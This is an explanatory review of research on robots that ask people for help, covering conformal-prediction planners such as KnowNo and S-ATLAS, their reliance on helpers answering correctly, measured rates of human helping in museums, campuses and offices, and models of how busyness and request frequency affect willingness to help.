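# Human responses to robot help requests: tolerance, trust and unreliable answers

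## When a robot asks for help, and what it assumes about the person

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for deciding when a robot should act and when it should ask. In its example, a person tells a household robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction does not specify which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire, a risk the robot could remove by asking a short question.

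A help request is a question or plea that a robot directs to a person because it cannot, or should not, continue alone. Engineers now use large language models to turn everyday instructions into robot plans, but these models sometimes produce wrong plans with high confidence. Because a robot that asks before every step is of little use and one that never asks will sometimes do harm, designers tend to aim for a set success rate, say 85% of tasks, with as few questions as possible. Some methods mathematically guarantee that rate, provided that the person always answers correctly and in time. This premise is called the oracle assumption.

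### What robots ask for, and whom they ask

A robot may ask for information, such as which drawer a person means, or for physical help, such as pressing a lift button or moving a chair out of the way. The two kinds of request differ mainly in how much effort they take from the person. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot arm that chooses between a request that takes little effort and one that takes more. If the instruction is unclear, the arm asks a question in words. If none of the motions it can generate would do the job, it asks a person to correct its movement with a hand controller, which is closer to physical help although the person never touches the object. When they added up human effort, they counted a clarifying question as a single time step of intervention, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering.

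The helper, meaning the person who receives the request, may be the robot's user, a bystander or a paid remote operator. The user gave the instruction and is often the only one who knows what it meant. The user's answer to a question of preference is close to correct by definition, unless they misread the question or change their mind. A bystander, such as a pedestrian beside a stuck delivery robot, has no obligation to help and usually does not know the robot's task. They can say whether a door is locked but not which of two parcels the customer ordered. A remote operator is on duty and trained, but sees the scene only through the robot's cameras. Operators of driverless cars work this way when they give remote assistance, which means giving a vehicle information or advice without steering it. The outcome of the school bus incident described under "Checking an answer before acting on it"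 depended on an answer of this kind.

In Ren and colleagues' set-up, the helper is the user, who gives a possibly ambiguous instruction and later clarifies it. The oracle assumption is easiest to justify in this case, because the helper is also the source of the right answer. Ren and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out people who supply facts about the robot's surroundings.

### How the robot decides to ask

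A language model can attach a probability to each option it considers, but options it rates at 90% may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for this. It uses past cases with known answers to turn the model's scores into sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

The designer first chooses the miss rate ε, the largest share of cases in which the robot's prediction set may lack the correct option. The designer then gathers calibration data, N past cases in which a person has labelled the correct option. Each case gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.1 give scores of 0.05 and 0.9. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold q. In a new case, the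 prediction set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. The robot acts if the set contains one option and asks for help if it contains several.

Suppose a designer has 19 calibration cases and sets ε at 0.1. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.78, the robot keeps options with a probability of 0.22 or more. If four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, it keeps the first two and asks the person to choose between them. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, it keeps only the first option and acts on it.

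This works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its still unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The probability that it falls in the first 18 places is 18/20, and there it lies at or below the threshold, so the correct option is in the prediction set (ties can only raise this probability). The probability that the set contains the correct option is called its coverage, which here is at least 90%. The argument holds even for a poor model, which gets larger sets and asks for help more often. It does require enough old cases. With ε at 0.1 and N below nine, the threshold's position exceeds N, so there is no score to serve as the threshold.

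The counting depends on exchangeability, which means that someone who saw all 20 cases in shuffled order could not tell which one was new. Ren and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Exchangeability fails if a robot's makers calibrate it in one kitchen and sell it for use in very different ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases, not for each type of case. If 80% of instructions are clear and have 98% coverage, while the other 20% are ambiguous and have 58% coverage, overall coverage still meets a 90% target, but the robot is much less reliable for a user who tends to speak ambiguously. In its basic form, the guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can leave a particular robot below its target. Ren and colleagues address this by calibrating more strictly than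 the target requires. They use 400 cases and choose the internal setting so that the promised rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets one might draw. For a promised miss rate of 0.15, their formula gives a setting of roughly 0.11.

### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues called their system KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". Earlier language-model planners either did not ask for clarification or relied on careful prompting to make the model express uncertainty. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, describe KnowNo as the first demonstration that conformal prediction can determine when a robot needs a user's help.

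The planner treats the choice of next step as a multiple-choice question. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction and proposes four different next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. The model then picks a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters are used as confidence values. The planner uses letters because the probability a model assigns to a full sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. If the prediction set holds more than one option, the robot asks the person an ordinary question based on the set, for example whether they like peanut butter. The person picks the correct option if the set contains it and otherwise halts the robot. If the correct option is "not listed", the person supplies the missing action. Labelling the 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for tasks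 with a single planning step and about four hours for tasks with several.

The experiments with physical robots covered three settings. In the table, the ask rate is the share of decisions at which the robot asked for help. Plan success means the robot settled on the right plan, and task success means it also carried out that plan.

| Setting | Target | Plan success | Task success | Ask rate | Plan success without help |
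|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 41% |
| Mobile robot in an office kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |
| Two-armed robot, every instruction ambiguous | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 trials | 92% | – |

Plan success was close to the target each time, but task success in the kitchen was not, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues exclude such failures from the guarantee. They also compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options to the set until their raw probabilities sum to a chosen level. When the simpler rule was tuned to the same plan success, the robot asked for help at 72% of the food-sorting steps and in 81% of the kitchen trials. In simulated tabletop tasks, with 200 trials for each method and setting, KnowNo stayed closer to its 85% target overall than any alternative.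 At some success levels, it needed up to 24% less help than the simpler rule.

The robots did well at deciding whether to ask, but these results show less about what happens after the question, because Ren and colleagues simulated the person's tastes in the food-sorting trials and assumed faithful answers in all their experiments. The food-sorting robot asked at least one question in 92% of its trials. It planned correctly 41% of the time without help and 76% with help, a 35-point gain that depends on the person never making a mistake.

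The promised success rate depends more on the person's help when the planner is weaker. Another language model tested, GPT-3.5, had a marked bias towards the letters D and E, whatever they stood for. Plan success still stayed at 87% because the robot's rate of asking for help rose to 86%. Conformal prediction made up for the weaker model by passing more decisions to the person.

### Where the proof needs a correct answer

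For a single-step task, Ren and colleagues derive the robot's success rate from coverage "under the assumption of accurate human help". If the person always picks correctly, the task can go wrong only when the correct option is missing from the set. That happens in at most a share ε of cases, so the robot succeeds in at least 1 − ε. Without this oracle assumption, coverage still holds, but it describes only the options the robot offers the person.

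The steps of a multi-step task are not exchangeable, because what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case. A sequence's score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. The threshold q comes from these sequence scores, and the robot applies it at every step. The lowest probability in a sequence reaches 1 − q exactly when all of them do, so a robot that builds its sets one step at a time gets the same result as one that could see the whole task in advance. With probability at least 1 − ε, every set contains the correct option.

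The proof then distinguishes three cases at each step:

- The set contains only the correct option. The robot acts on it and is right.
- The set contains the correct option and at least one other. The robot asks, the person picks the correct option, and the robot is right.
- The set does not contain the correct option. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens.

The calibration data support the claim about a single correct option and the limit on missing correct options. The proof also assumes that the person picks correctly, which those data do not test. "Recalculating the success guarantee for a helper who makes mistakes" calculates how much of the bound remains without that assumption.

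If the robot acts on a wrong answer early in a task, it also loses its coverage guarantee for the remaining steps, because the calibration sequences include only situations that follow correct actions.

The assumption becomes more demanding when several options would do. If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either is acceptable. But for tasks with several steps, the proof follows only the acceptable option that the model ranks highest at each step. Ren and colleagues therefore show the options in ranked order and ask the person to choose the highest acceptable one. If the person chooses the Sprite because they prefer it, even though the Coke is ranked higher, the answer is sensible but doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

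The option to halt gives some protection, but only when the robot asks for help. If its set contains several options and all of them are wrong, the robot asks, and the person may notice the problem. When the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot acts without asking, so even a perfect helper can't prevent the error.

### The same premise in a team of robots

Wang and colleagues extended the method to teams. In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose their actions in turn, each using its own language model and taking into account the choices already made. A robot whose prediction set contains several options can first ask its teammates for help, and the team then replans the current step in a different order. If this does not narrow the set to one option within a fixed number of attempts, the robot shows the set to a human operator, who either picks a feasible action from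 it or halts the operation. If several actions are feasible, the operator must pick the one with the highest model score, so the robot must also display the scores.

Replanning in a new order is a limited substitute for asking a person. Wang and colleagues tried it on five scenarios in which a robot was unsure, and in two of them the set of options shrank to one. The new order changes little of the text the models read and adds no information about what the user wants.

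The main test used 110 simulated household missions for teams of one to 15 robots, with the replanning step switched off. With GPT-3.5, the planner succeeded in 94.6% of missions when the target was 90%, and in 96.6% when the target was 95%. It asked for help on 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively. With the smaller Llama 2-7b, it asked on 25% and 40%, shifting work from the model to the person, as in KnowNo. Even a low rate per decision can mean several questions per mission. Ten robots that plan over ten steps make 100 decisions, so at 4.4% an operator would answer four or five questions before the team could move.

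The success theorem for S-ATLAS has the same structure as the one for KnowNo. Wang and colleagues write that when the sets contain the correct plan, the robots will select it "assuming users who faithfully provide help". They add that if users don't do so, a distribution shift may occur, because the calibration sequences contain only correct decisions. The theorem gives no success rate for users who are sometimes wrong.

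### Conformal help-seeking in 2025 and 2026

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still presents the rule in its original form, in which the robot proceeds if it has one option and asks for help if it has several. The survey also lists later work that separates uncertainty caused by an ambiguous instruction from uncertainty caused by a difficult task. The distinction matters when choosing whom to ask, because a user can say what an instruction meant but may know no better than the robot how to carry out a hard task.

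Much of the newer research removes assumptions about the robot. Yuan and colleagues object to KnowNo's assumption that the robot can execute any plan it chooses. Their own system samples ten possible motions, predicts the outcome of each, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then judges which descriptions fit the instruction, with "none of the above" always included as a choice. The robot acts if only one motion remains, asks a question if several choices remain, and requests manual correction if only "none of the above" remains. When the task was to place a cup in a bin, people had to intervene in 6% of time steps, compared with 16% for a method that asks whenever several copies of the control model disagree and 10% for one in which a person watches and steps in at will.

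The system guarantees that in at least 1 − ε of scenarios the robot either executes a correct motion or selects the right kind of request. This guarantee does not cover what the person says in reply. After a question, the model summarises the user's answer and replaces the original instruction with the summary. The robot checks its options against the new instruction and asks again until one remains. This handles vague answers quite well, because a vague answer leaves several options open and leads to another question. If the answer is wrong, however, the robot judges everything that follows against it and no longer has the original wording, which might have exposed the mistake.

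Another line of work tries to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune the planning model so that conformal prediction produces smaller sets, and reports fewer help requests than its baselines. Asking less often gives people fewer chances to answer wrongly, but it does not change the effect of each wrong answer. The remaining questions may also be harder, so a larger share of the answers could be wrong.

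*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) concerns robots that must find a particular object in a camera image. One of its policies forms a conformal set of candidate regions and confirms them until it has identified the target. If a person does the confirming, a mistaken "yes" would end the search at the wrong object even if the set contained the right one.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) departs most clearly from the oracle assumption. It studies models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, and it uses risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that doesn't use prediction sets. A small added network estimates how far the robot's next movement is likely to be from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot hands the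 decision to the expert. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues run complete tasks with the expert taking part, count the failures, and accept a threshold only if so few failures would be unlikely at a failure rate above the target. With 100 runs, a target failure rate of 20%, ten candidate thresholds and a 5% overall chance of error, a threshold would pass with at most nine failures.

Because the test counts failed tasks, an expert's mistakes during calibration count against the threshold like any others. Liu and colleagues' theoretical upper bound on the robot's failure rate reflects this by adding the failure rate of the expert working alone to terms for the risk in the movements the robot makes by itself.

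In the simulated experiments, the robots met the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. The expert helping them was another trained control policy, not a person. It responded every time, and for one of the three robot models it made 49% of all decisions on average, rising to 66% on the longest tasks. A person who did as much would more or less be operating the robot. The certified success rate also applies only to the helper who took part in the calibration runs, so a company that calibrates with its best operator cannot assume the same rate when beginners staff the night shift.

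## Estimating how many people will help

A robot that depends on passers-by has no fixed helper who could take part in its calibration. Its designer has to estimate how often anyone will help at all. Published figures range from about 3% to about 90%. Places and requests differ between studies, but much of this range comes from which people the researchers counted.

### Counting the people who drop out

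To help a robot, a person must pass close enough to see or hear it, notice the request, respond, agree, and finish the task. People drop out at each step. Someone wearing headphones may never notice the request, and someone who agrees to hold a lift door may let go too early.

In an invented example, a robot without arms spends a day beside a lift and asks people to press the button.

| Step | People | Share of previous step | Share of all who passed |
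|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the robot | 400 | – | 100% |
| Noticed the request | 160 | 40% | 40% |
| Responded | 50 | 31% | 12.5% |
| Agreed | 40 | 80% | 10% |
| Completed the help | 36 | 90% | 9% |

The robot's maker could report an 80% acceptance rate, because 40 of the 50 people who responded said yes. The building's manager could report from the same data that 9% of people helped, because 36 of the 400 who passed completed the task. Both figures are correct, but the manager can use only the second to estimate how long the robot will block the lift lobby.

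If 30 people pass per hour and 9% of them help, a helper comes along every 22 minutes on average (60 minutes divided by 30 × 0.09). Someone who assumed 80% would expect a wait of two and a half minutes. The error matters more when the robot has a deadline. If people arrive at random and decide independently, the chance that nobody helps in time is e^(−λpT), where λ is the number of people passing per hour, p is the share who help and T is the deadline in hours. With a ten-minute deadline, that chance is 64% if 9% of people help and 2% if 80% do.

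Separate counts also show where an improvement would help. In the example, 240 people never noticed the request, and only ten responded but refused. A better position or a clearer sound could therefore gain far more helpers than more persuasive wording.

### Strangers in public places

Some of the most complete counts come from a science museum in Tsukuba, Japan. For *Impact of Table-Top Robots on Questionnaire Response Rates at a Science Museum*, Natori, Iio and colleagues (2025) put a visitor questionnaire on a desk in an exhibition corridor. On some days a loudspeaker asked people to fill it in while a small robot gestured, on others the loudspeaker asked without the robot, and on the rest nothing called out to visitors. Each arrangement ran for seven days, in mixed order. A contractor counted 8,644 passing visitors from video, excluding very young children.

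On average, 10.3% of passersby answered at least one question when the robot was there, compared with 6.0% with the voice alone and 3.5% with no call. The robot and its voice together therefore added about seven percentage points. Visitors' written comments were about half as long with the robot as with no call, so the amount of information did not increase in proportion to the number of forms.

The daily rates ranged from 6.7% to 13.0% with the robot and from 2.3% to 11.0% with the loudspeaker voice, so a trial lasting one day per arrangement could easily have put the voice ahead. In the second half of the experiment the voice did almost as well as the robot, so Natori and colleagues ran a second comparison at the museum's exit, over 16 weekend days and 8,410 visitors. The robot again did better, but the rates fell to 3.2% with the robot and 1.2% with the voice. They suggest the rates fell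 because visitors in the corridor may have taken the robot for an exhibit. Even these lower rates may be higher than other settings would produce, because many of the visitors were children and people who choose a science museum tend to like robots. For comparison, they cite two earlier studies in shopping malls, which found that about 3.6% of all passers-by interacted with a robot that called out to them.

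Rates of helping look much higher when researchers count only the people the robot addressed. In *I Can't Help Myself!* (2025), Liang, Ricci and colleagues drove a screen on wheels through two university buildings and asked strangers for directions to places up to 20 metres away. In one condition, the screen showed the remote operator's face. In the other, it showed a sound wave and software made the operator's voice robotic, so that the robot seemed autonomous. People gave directions in 34 of 51 cases (67%) when they could see the operator and 34 of 151 (23%) when they could not. They also offered extra help, such as walking with the robot or opening doors, in 26% of interactions with a visible operator and 3% of the others.

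People will therefore probably refuse a robot that asks strangers in its own name far more often than one with a human face on its screen, at least in places like these. The size of the gap is less certain. The seemingly autonomous robot had a black screen whenever it was silent, which may have put people off. Liang and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment in which people helped a robot faster when they believed it was autonomous, and suggest that the task or the robot's shape may explain the different result.

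The estimate also depends on how the researchers counted helpers. They treated a group that gave directions together as one interaction, and they left out helpers who refused consent, knew the operator or the project, or had taken part before. After these exclusions, the 34 interactions in each condition involved 46 people with the visible operator and 47 without. If the 51 and 151 are individual people, as the paper's wording suggests, the rates per person are 90% with the visible operator and 31% without. Anyone using such a figure needs to decide whether three friends who stop together count as one potential helper or three.

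In *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil had a small humanoid robot ask people on a Florida campus to open a door. Of the 45 passers-by it addressed, 19 (42%) helped. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 57%. The total combines three phrasings of the request, whose results did not differ significantly.

| Request | Counted against | Share who helped |
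|---|---|---|
| Directions, operator's face visible (Liang and colleagues) | Cases in which the robot asked | 67% |
| Directions, seemingly autonomous robot (Liang and colleagues) | Cases in which the robot asked | 23% |
| Opening a door (Alarifi and colleagues) | People addressed | 42% |
| Questionnaire in the corridor, robot (Natori and colleagues) | Everyone who passed | 10.3% |
| Questionnaire at the exit, robot (Natori and colleagues) | Everyone who passed | 3.2% |

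None of these rates can be safely applied to a new site. Fallatah, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Please Buy Me a Coffee?*, found that helpfulness towards a robot varied with microcultures, their term for the habits and norms people share in a particular location. *How was your stay?*, a study of robots that collect feedback from hotel guests, found that the robot's position in the building affected response rates more than changes in its behaviour did. A designer may learn more from counting responses at the intended spot for a week than from any published average.

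*Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people's initial view of whether one ought to help a delivery robot depended on how familiar they were with such robots and how socially intelligent they thought the robots were. Seeing others help changed how obliged they felt to help. If the same happens on real pavements, acceptance could grow as people see their neighbours free stuck robots, and a helping rate measured in the first week would soon be out of date.

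### People who share a building with the robot

In an office, colleagues meet the same robot repeatedly, and some of them benefit from its work. *To help or not to help a service robot* (Hüttenrauch and Severinson Eklundh, 2006) is an early study of such a setting. The robot, Cero, fetched and carried things for people with limited mobility and sometimes needed someone to load or unload an object. The researchers had it ask for help from people who had never met it and had no official business with it. These bystanders were willing to help to some degree, depending on the situation and how busy they were.

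The CoBot robots at Carnegie Mellon University worked under similar conditions for longer. They could find their own way around but had no arms. In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues describe a two-week period when one robot served four floors for two hours every weekday and completed 140 tasks. It relied on the people who had booked a task, or who worked at the task's destination, to load objects and confirm that it could leave. It also relied on whoever was at the lift to press buttons and hold the door.

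Over the two weeks, the robot spent 78 minutes waiting for help at the start and end of tasks, or about 33 seconds per task. It spent another 62 minutes waiting for help with the lift, just under a minute for each of the 66 tasks that involved changing floors. Veloso and colleagues conclude that occupants were willing to help, including those who had never booked the robot.

The short waits support that conclusion, but they don't give an acceptance rate. A one-minute wait could mean that four people ignored the robot before a fifth helped, or that the first person to arrive helped at once. Two of the robot's rules also limited how bad the record could look. After five minutes without help, it emailed the research group, though it seldom had to. If nobody confirmed the end of a task, it marked the task as complete and drove on.

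Novelty probably shortened the waits as well. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, also report 66 tasks between floors with an average wait of one minute, apparently from the same deployment. Their observations of the building suggested that someone came to the lift only once every five to ten minutes, depending on the floor. They attribute the shorter waits to people following the robot out of interest. In a later phase, when the novelty had worn off, the robot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before going to look for someone in an office.

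The robot's behaviour changed between the two phases, so the averages don't accurately measure how much interest faded. In the first phase it waited at the lift until someone helped, but in the second it stopped waiting after a set time. This limit kept the second average down, so the loss of helpers may have been larger than the threefold increase suggests. A maker who plans staffing from a two-week pilot is likely to provide too little backup.

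### Who owes the robot help, and why people refuse

The people in these studies had very different reasons to help. Someone who has booked a delivery wants it to arrive. Someone waiting for the lift is about to press the button anyway, so helping takes almost no extra effort. It takes more effort for an office worker who has to get up and walk to the lift. A stranger on a pavement gains nothing by helping and hasn't agreed to do so.

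People who have agreed in advance seem to respond far more often. In *Real-Time Building and Comfort Data Collection Using Mobile Robots* (2024), a robot with a touchscreen asked 34 participants in three offices how comfortable they were. The response rate rose from 12.5% for an email survey to about 90% for the robot. These people had already joined a study, so the figure is weak evidence about passers-by, but it gives some idea of how often staff might respond if they have accepted the robot as part of their work.

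An owner at home is much like the person who books a delivery, since refusing to help leaves their own task undone. With paid operators, willingness is hardly a concern, and the limits are cost and attention. Alarifi and colleagues note that supervisors are expensive and may be busy with other robots when a request arrives. A robot can ask people nearby first and turn to paid help only when they fail to respond, as the CoBot team did informally with its emails. The operators' workload then depends on the bystanders' acceptance rate. If 30 robots each make ten requests a day, operators have 120 requests to answer when bystanders deal with 60% of them, and 210 when bystanders deal with 30%.

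Reasons for refusing are harder to study because people who refuse tend to walk away. Liang and colleagues could not interview them or analyse their videos because they had not consented to take part. Most of those who refused aloud said "no", "I'm sorry" or "I don't know", and others ignored the robot. One person swore at the robot and told it to die while looking at the operator's face. Some of those who said "I don't know" may have been willing but unable to help, and a robot that records them all as unhelpful will be wrong about those people.

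Alarifi and colleagues surveyed both people who had helped the robot and people who had refused, asking whether it should have said more about its abilities or its next action. Judging by their percentages, 6 of the 25 people who wanted more information had helped (24%), compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't want more (72%). Some wanted to know what the robot intended, or whether it would go through the door once they had opened it. This suggests that some people didn't help because they were unsure what was going on. The evidence is weak, however, because people answered after making their decision, and those who refused may have preferred to blame a lack of information than admit a lack of interest.

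The presence of other people can also make someone less likely to help a robot. The preprint *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, reports this effect in two experiments, with 401 and 616 participants. The same effect is well known from emergencies where a person needs help. Crowding therefore affects the waiting-time formula in two opposing ways, because more people pass per hour but each may be less likely to help. People in a group may also react differently from one another. When Liang and colleagues' robot approached two people, one refused and hid from it, while the other started talking to a passer-by and gave directions only later.

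The presence of researchers may also affect how many people help. One of Liang and colleagues' experimenters stayed near the robot to obtain consent and conduct interviews, whereas Alarifi and colleagues controlled theirs from behind the glass wall of a study area so that passers-by would not notice them. A visible researcher could make people more likely to help because they feel watched, or less likely because they think the researcher should deal with the robot. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which effect is stronger. A robot in ordinary use has no researcher nearby, so the final count before a launch should come from days when nobody from the project is in sight.

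### What people say they would do

Surveys are cheaper than field trials, but they record only what people say they would do. Rosenthal and Veloso recruited 50 people through a university website and asked them to imagine helping a robot in an office building. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17.4% said they would come from anywhere in the building. When the robot needed help at the lift, it could ask someone in a nearby office or first check whether anyone was already at the lift. Participants thought it should check the lift first in 60% of cases. For help with making coffee, the figure was 80%. If nobody else had been at the lift when they helped, 69% were willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if they had arrived to find someone there who could have helped instead. Even in the second case, 83% said they would help again at some point.

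These answers are useful for comparing options. They suggest that the robot should try the lift before knocking on doors, and that a pointless interruption reduces people's goodwill towards it. But they are a poor basis for predicting how many people will get up to help a real robot on a busy afternoon. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had some evidence of actual behaviour. Rosenthal and Veloso mention earlier work in which office workers left their desks to move chairs out of a robot's way.

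Larger surveys have the same limit. *An insight into humans helping Robots* surveyed two German-speaking samples, of 414 and 541 people, about robots in delivery, medical, service and security roles. People with more positive attitudes to robots reported more willingness to help, and answers also varied with context. A humanlike appearance made no difference. A designer could use such results to choose between sites, then measure how often people help at the chosen one. Comparing a survey's 83% with the 23% that Liang and colleagues observed would exaggerate the gap between what people say and what they do, because the people, requests and buildings were all different. To measure that gap, researchers would have to survey the same people the robot later asks for help.

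### When the robot learns who says yes

Once a robot has a record of who helped, it can save time by going to those people first. Rosenthal and Veloso's planning method ranks occupied offices by their distance, the chance that the person is busy, and the person's willingness to help, based partly on past experience. The robot then goes to the top-ranked office. In their simulations, checking the lift before trying offices halved the number of office visits on the floor where someone came to the lift every five minutes, and cut it by 20% on the floor where someone came every ten. This lowers the total burden on office workers, but the remaining visits may still fall on a few people.

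A small difference in willingness is enough to cause this. Suppose that five of ten colleagues agree to 70% of requests, the other five agree to 50%, and the robot makes 20 requests a week. If it asks everyone equally often, it gets help 12 times, seven times from the first group and five from the second. If it asks only the first group, it gets help 14 times. The robot gains two favours a week, but the first group does twice as many favours and is interrupted twice as often. The robot also stops collecting evidence about the second group, so it will not find out if they become more willing.

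The burden could fall more heavily on women. If women in an office agree to small favours more often, perhaps because colleagues expect it of them, a robot with no information about gender will still learn to ask them first. The field studies described here do not settle whether this happens. Liang and colleagues, for example, collected no demographic data.

Rosenthal and Veloso's method partly remedies this problem by also accounting for how recently and how often the robot has asked each person, which their survey participants said would affect their willingness. But it spreads requests only as far as doing so helps the robot get its task done, so it still favours a person who never complains or refuses. A fixed limit on requests per person would protect that person too. In the example, a limit of two requests a week would restore the equal split, but the robot would lose the two extra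 favours. To see whether a limit is needed, a building's manager has to count how many requests each person receives, including those they refuse, because the overall acceptance rate can rise while fewer people do the work.

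## Setting how often and when to ask

A limit on requests per person protects willing colleagues, but someone has to choose the limit. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) varied how often a robot asked for help and how busy people were when it asked. Busyness had a much larger effect than frequency. Frequent requests reduced helping only among people who had something else to do.

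### An office game with 1,260 requests

Nanavati and colleagues ran the experiment online during the COVID-19 pandemic, as a game set in an office building with 31 rooms. Each participant played an IT administrator who walked from room to room maintaining computers and lost points for starting a job late. A mail robot, described as new to the building, sometimes asked the player to lead it to a room. The player could lead it there, click "Can't Help" or ignore it.

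Busyness was the shortest time in which the player could reach the next job, divided by the time available. A value of 0 meant a break with no time limit. At 1/7 ("medium"), the player had barely enough time to help the robot and still start the job on time. At 1/3 ("high"), the player had barely enough time to do the job without helping. Every player experienced all three levels. Asking frequency was the share of the robot's last five encounters with the player in which it had asked for help. Each of the 140 players had a robot with one of five frequencies, from 0.2 to 1.0.

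Players led the robot to the right room in 29.3% of the 1,260 requests, clicked "Can't Help" in 21.3% and ignored the robot in 45.3%. In the other 4.1%, they helped wrongly or by mistake, for example by agreeing and then immediately telling the robot to stop following. These were about one in eight of the requests that players agreed to help with. The five groups were the same size, so players whose robot always asked received about 420 of the requests, while those whose robot asked least received only about 84. The overall rate therefore gives more weight to players who received more requests, and the results for the lowest frequency are the least certain.

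Busier players helped much less often. Asking frequency had no significant effect by itself, but its interaction with busyness was significant. Frequency made no difference during breaks, but the busier players were, the less they helped a robot that asked often.

After the game, players filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on the workload of a task. Their ratings of mental demand peaked at a frequency of 0.4 instead of rising steadily, and the only significant difference that Nanavati and colleagues report is between 0.4 and 0.2. They suggest that a robot with a frequency of 0.4 asks too often to be a novelty and too rarely for people to get used to helping it, but they did not test this. One unexplained peak is not enough to conclude that people find a robot easier to live with at 0.6 than at 0.4. Players' ratings of the robot's social qualities did not differ significantly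 between frequencies.

### The chance that a particular person helps

Nanavati and colleagues fitted a logistic model to these responses. It gives the probability of help as 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here b is busyness, ρ is asking frequency and h is the person's own helpfulness, which is 0 for an average person. During a break b is 0, so the last two terms are 0 and an average person helps with a probability of 49%, however often the robot asks. At medium busyness, f is −1.14 if the robot asks at one encounter in five, which gives a 24% probability of help. If the robot asks at every encounter, f is −2.12 and the probability falls to 11%.

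The model also shows how much extra help a robot gets by asking more often. The table gives its predictions for 20 encounters with an average person.

| Asking frequency | Requests | Chance of help, medium busyness | Times helped | Chance of help, high busyness | Times helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 24% | 1.0 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 4.1% | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 16% | 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.28 |
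| 0.8 | 16 | 13% | 2.1 | 1.3% | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 11% | 2.1 | 0.8% | 0.15 |

At medium busyness, the last eight requests bring almost no extra help. At high busyness, a robot that always asks gets less help in total than one that asks in two out of every five encounters.

Differences between people are larger than any of these effects. In the model, h is normally distributed with a variance of 5.89, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. At medium busyness and the lowest frequency, a person one standard deviation above average has a 78% chance of helping, while a person one standard deviation below average has a 3% chance. Players gave very different reasons for helping or not. Some thought helping was the job of whoever was responsible for the robot, some thought a robot ought to know the layout of the building, and one felt sorry for it because everyone has been new at work.

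Because of this spread, the model predicts that a whole office would accept about 35% and 24% of requests, compared with 24% and 11% for an average person, since the most helpful people raise the mean. For the same reason, total help at high busyness peaks at a higher frequency in a mixed group, about 0.6.

### A planner that learns whom to ask

A robot can learn how helpful a new person is. Nanavati and colleagues built a planner that decides at each encounter whether to ask for help or walk past. It starts with the distribution of helpfulness from the first experiment and updates its estimate for the person after each response. It may ask a stranger partly to find out how helpful they are. In tests on players it had not seen, the model mispredicted 22% of responses, so the researchers made each response change the estimate less than it would under the standard formula.

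The robot earned one point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request. Without help, it picked one of the 31 rooms at random. Ignoring what the robot may learn from a request and how the request affects later ones, asking raises the expected score when the probability of help exceeds about 21% (0.2 divided by 30/31). An average person at medium busyness is therefore barely worth asking at a frequency of 0.2 and not worth asking at 0.4.

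In a second experiment, 100 people played with the full planner and with one of two simpler versions. One version ignored differences between people, and the other ignored busyness and asking frequency. The robot met each player 20 times per game.

| Planner | Requests | Times helped | Times not helped | Right rooms reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.74 |
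| Ignores differences between people | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 1.87 |
| Ignores busyness and frequency | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.80 |

The full planner's reward was about 1.5 times as high, but this ratio depends on the penalty of 0.2 per request. Its robot reached only 11% to 13% more rooms, and that difference was not significant. Its main benefit was that it made fewer requests that people would have turned down. Players also found the version that ignored individual differences more awkward, and one wrote that the full planner's robot "stayed away after telling it no". Their workload ratings did not differ, even though the full planner asked about a fifth to a quarter less often.

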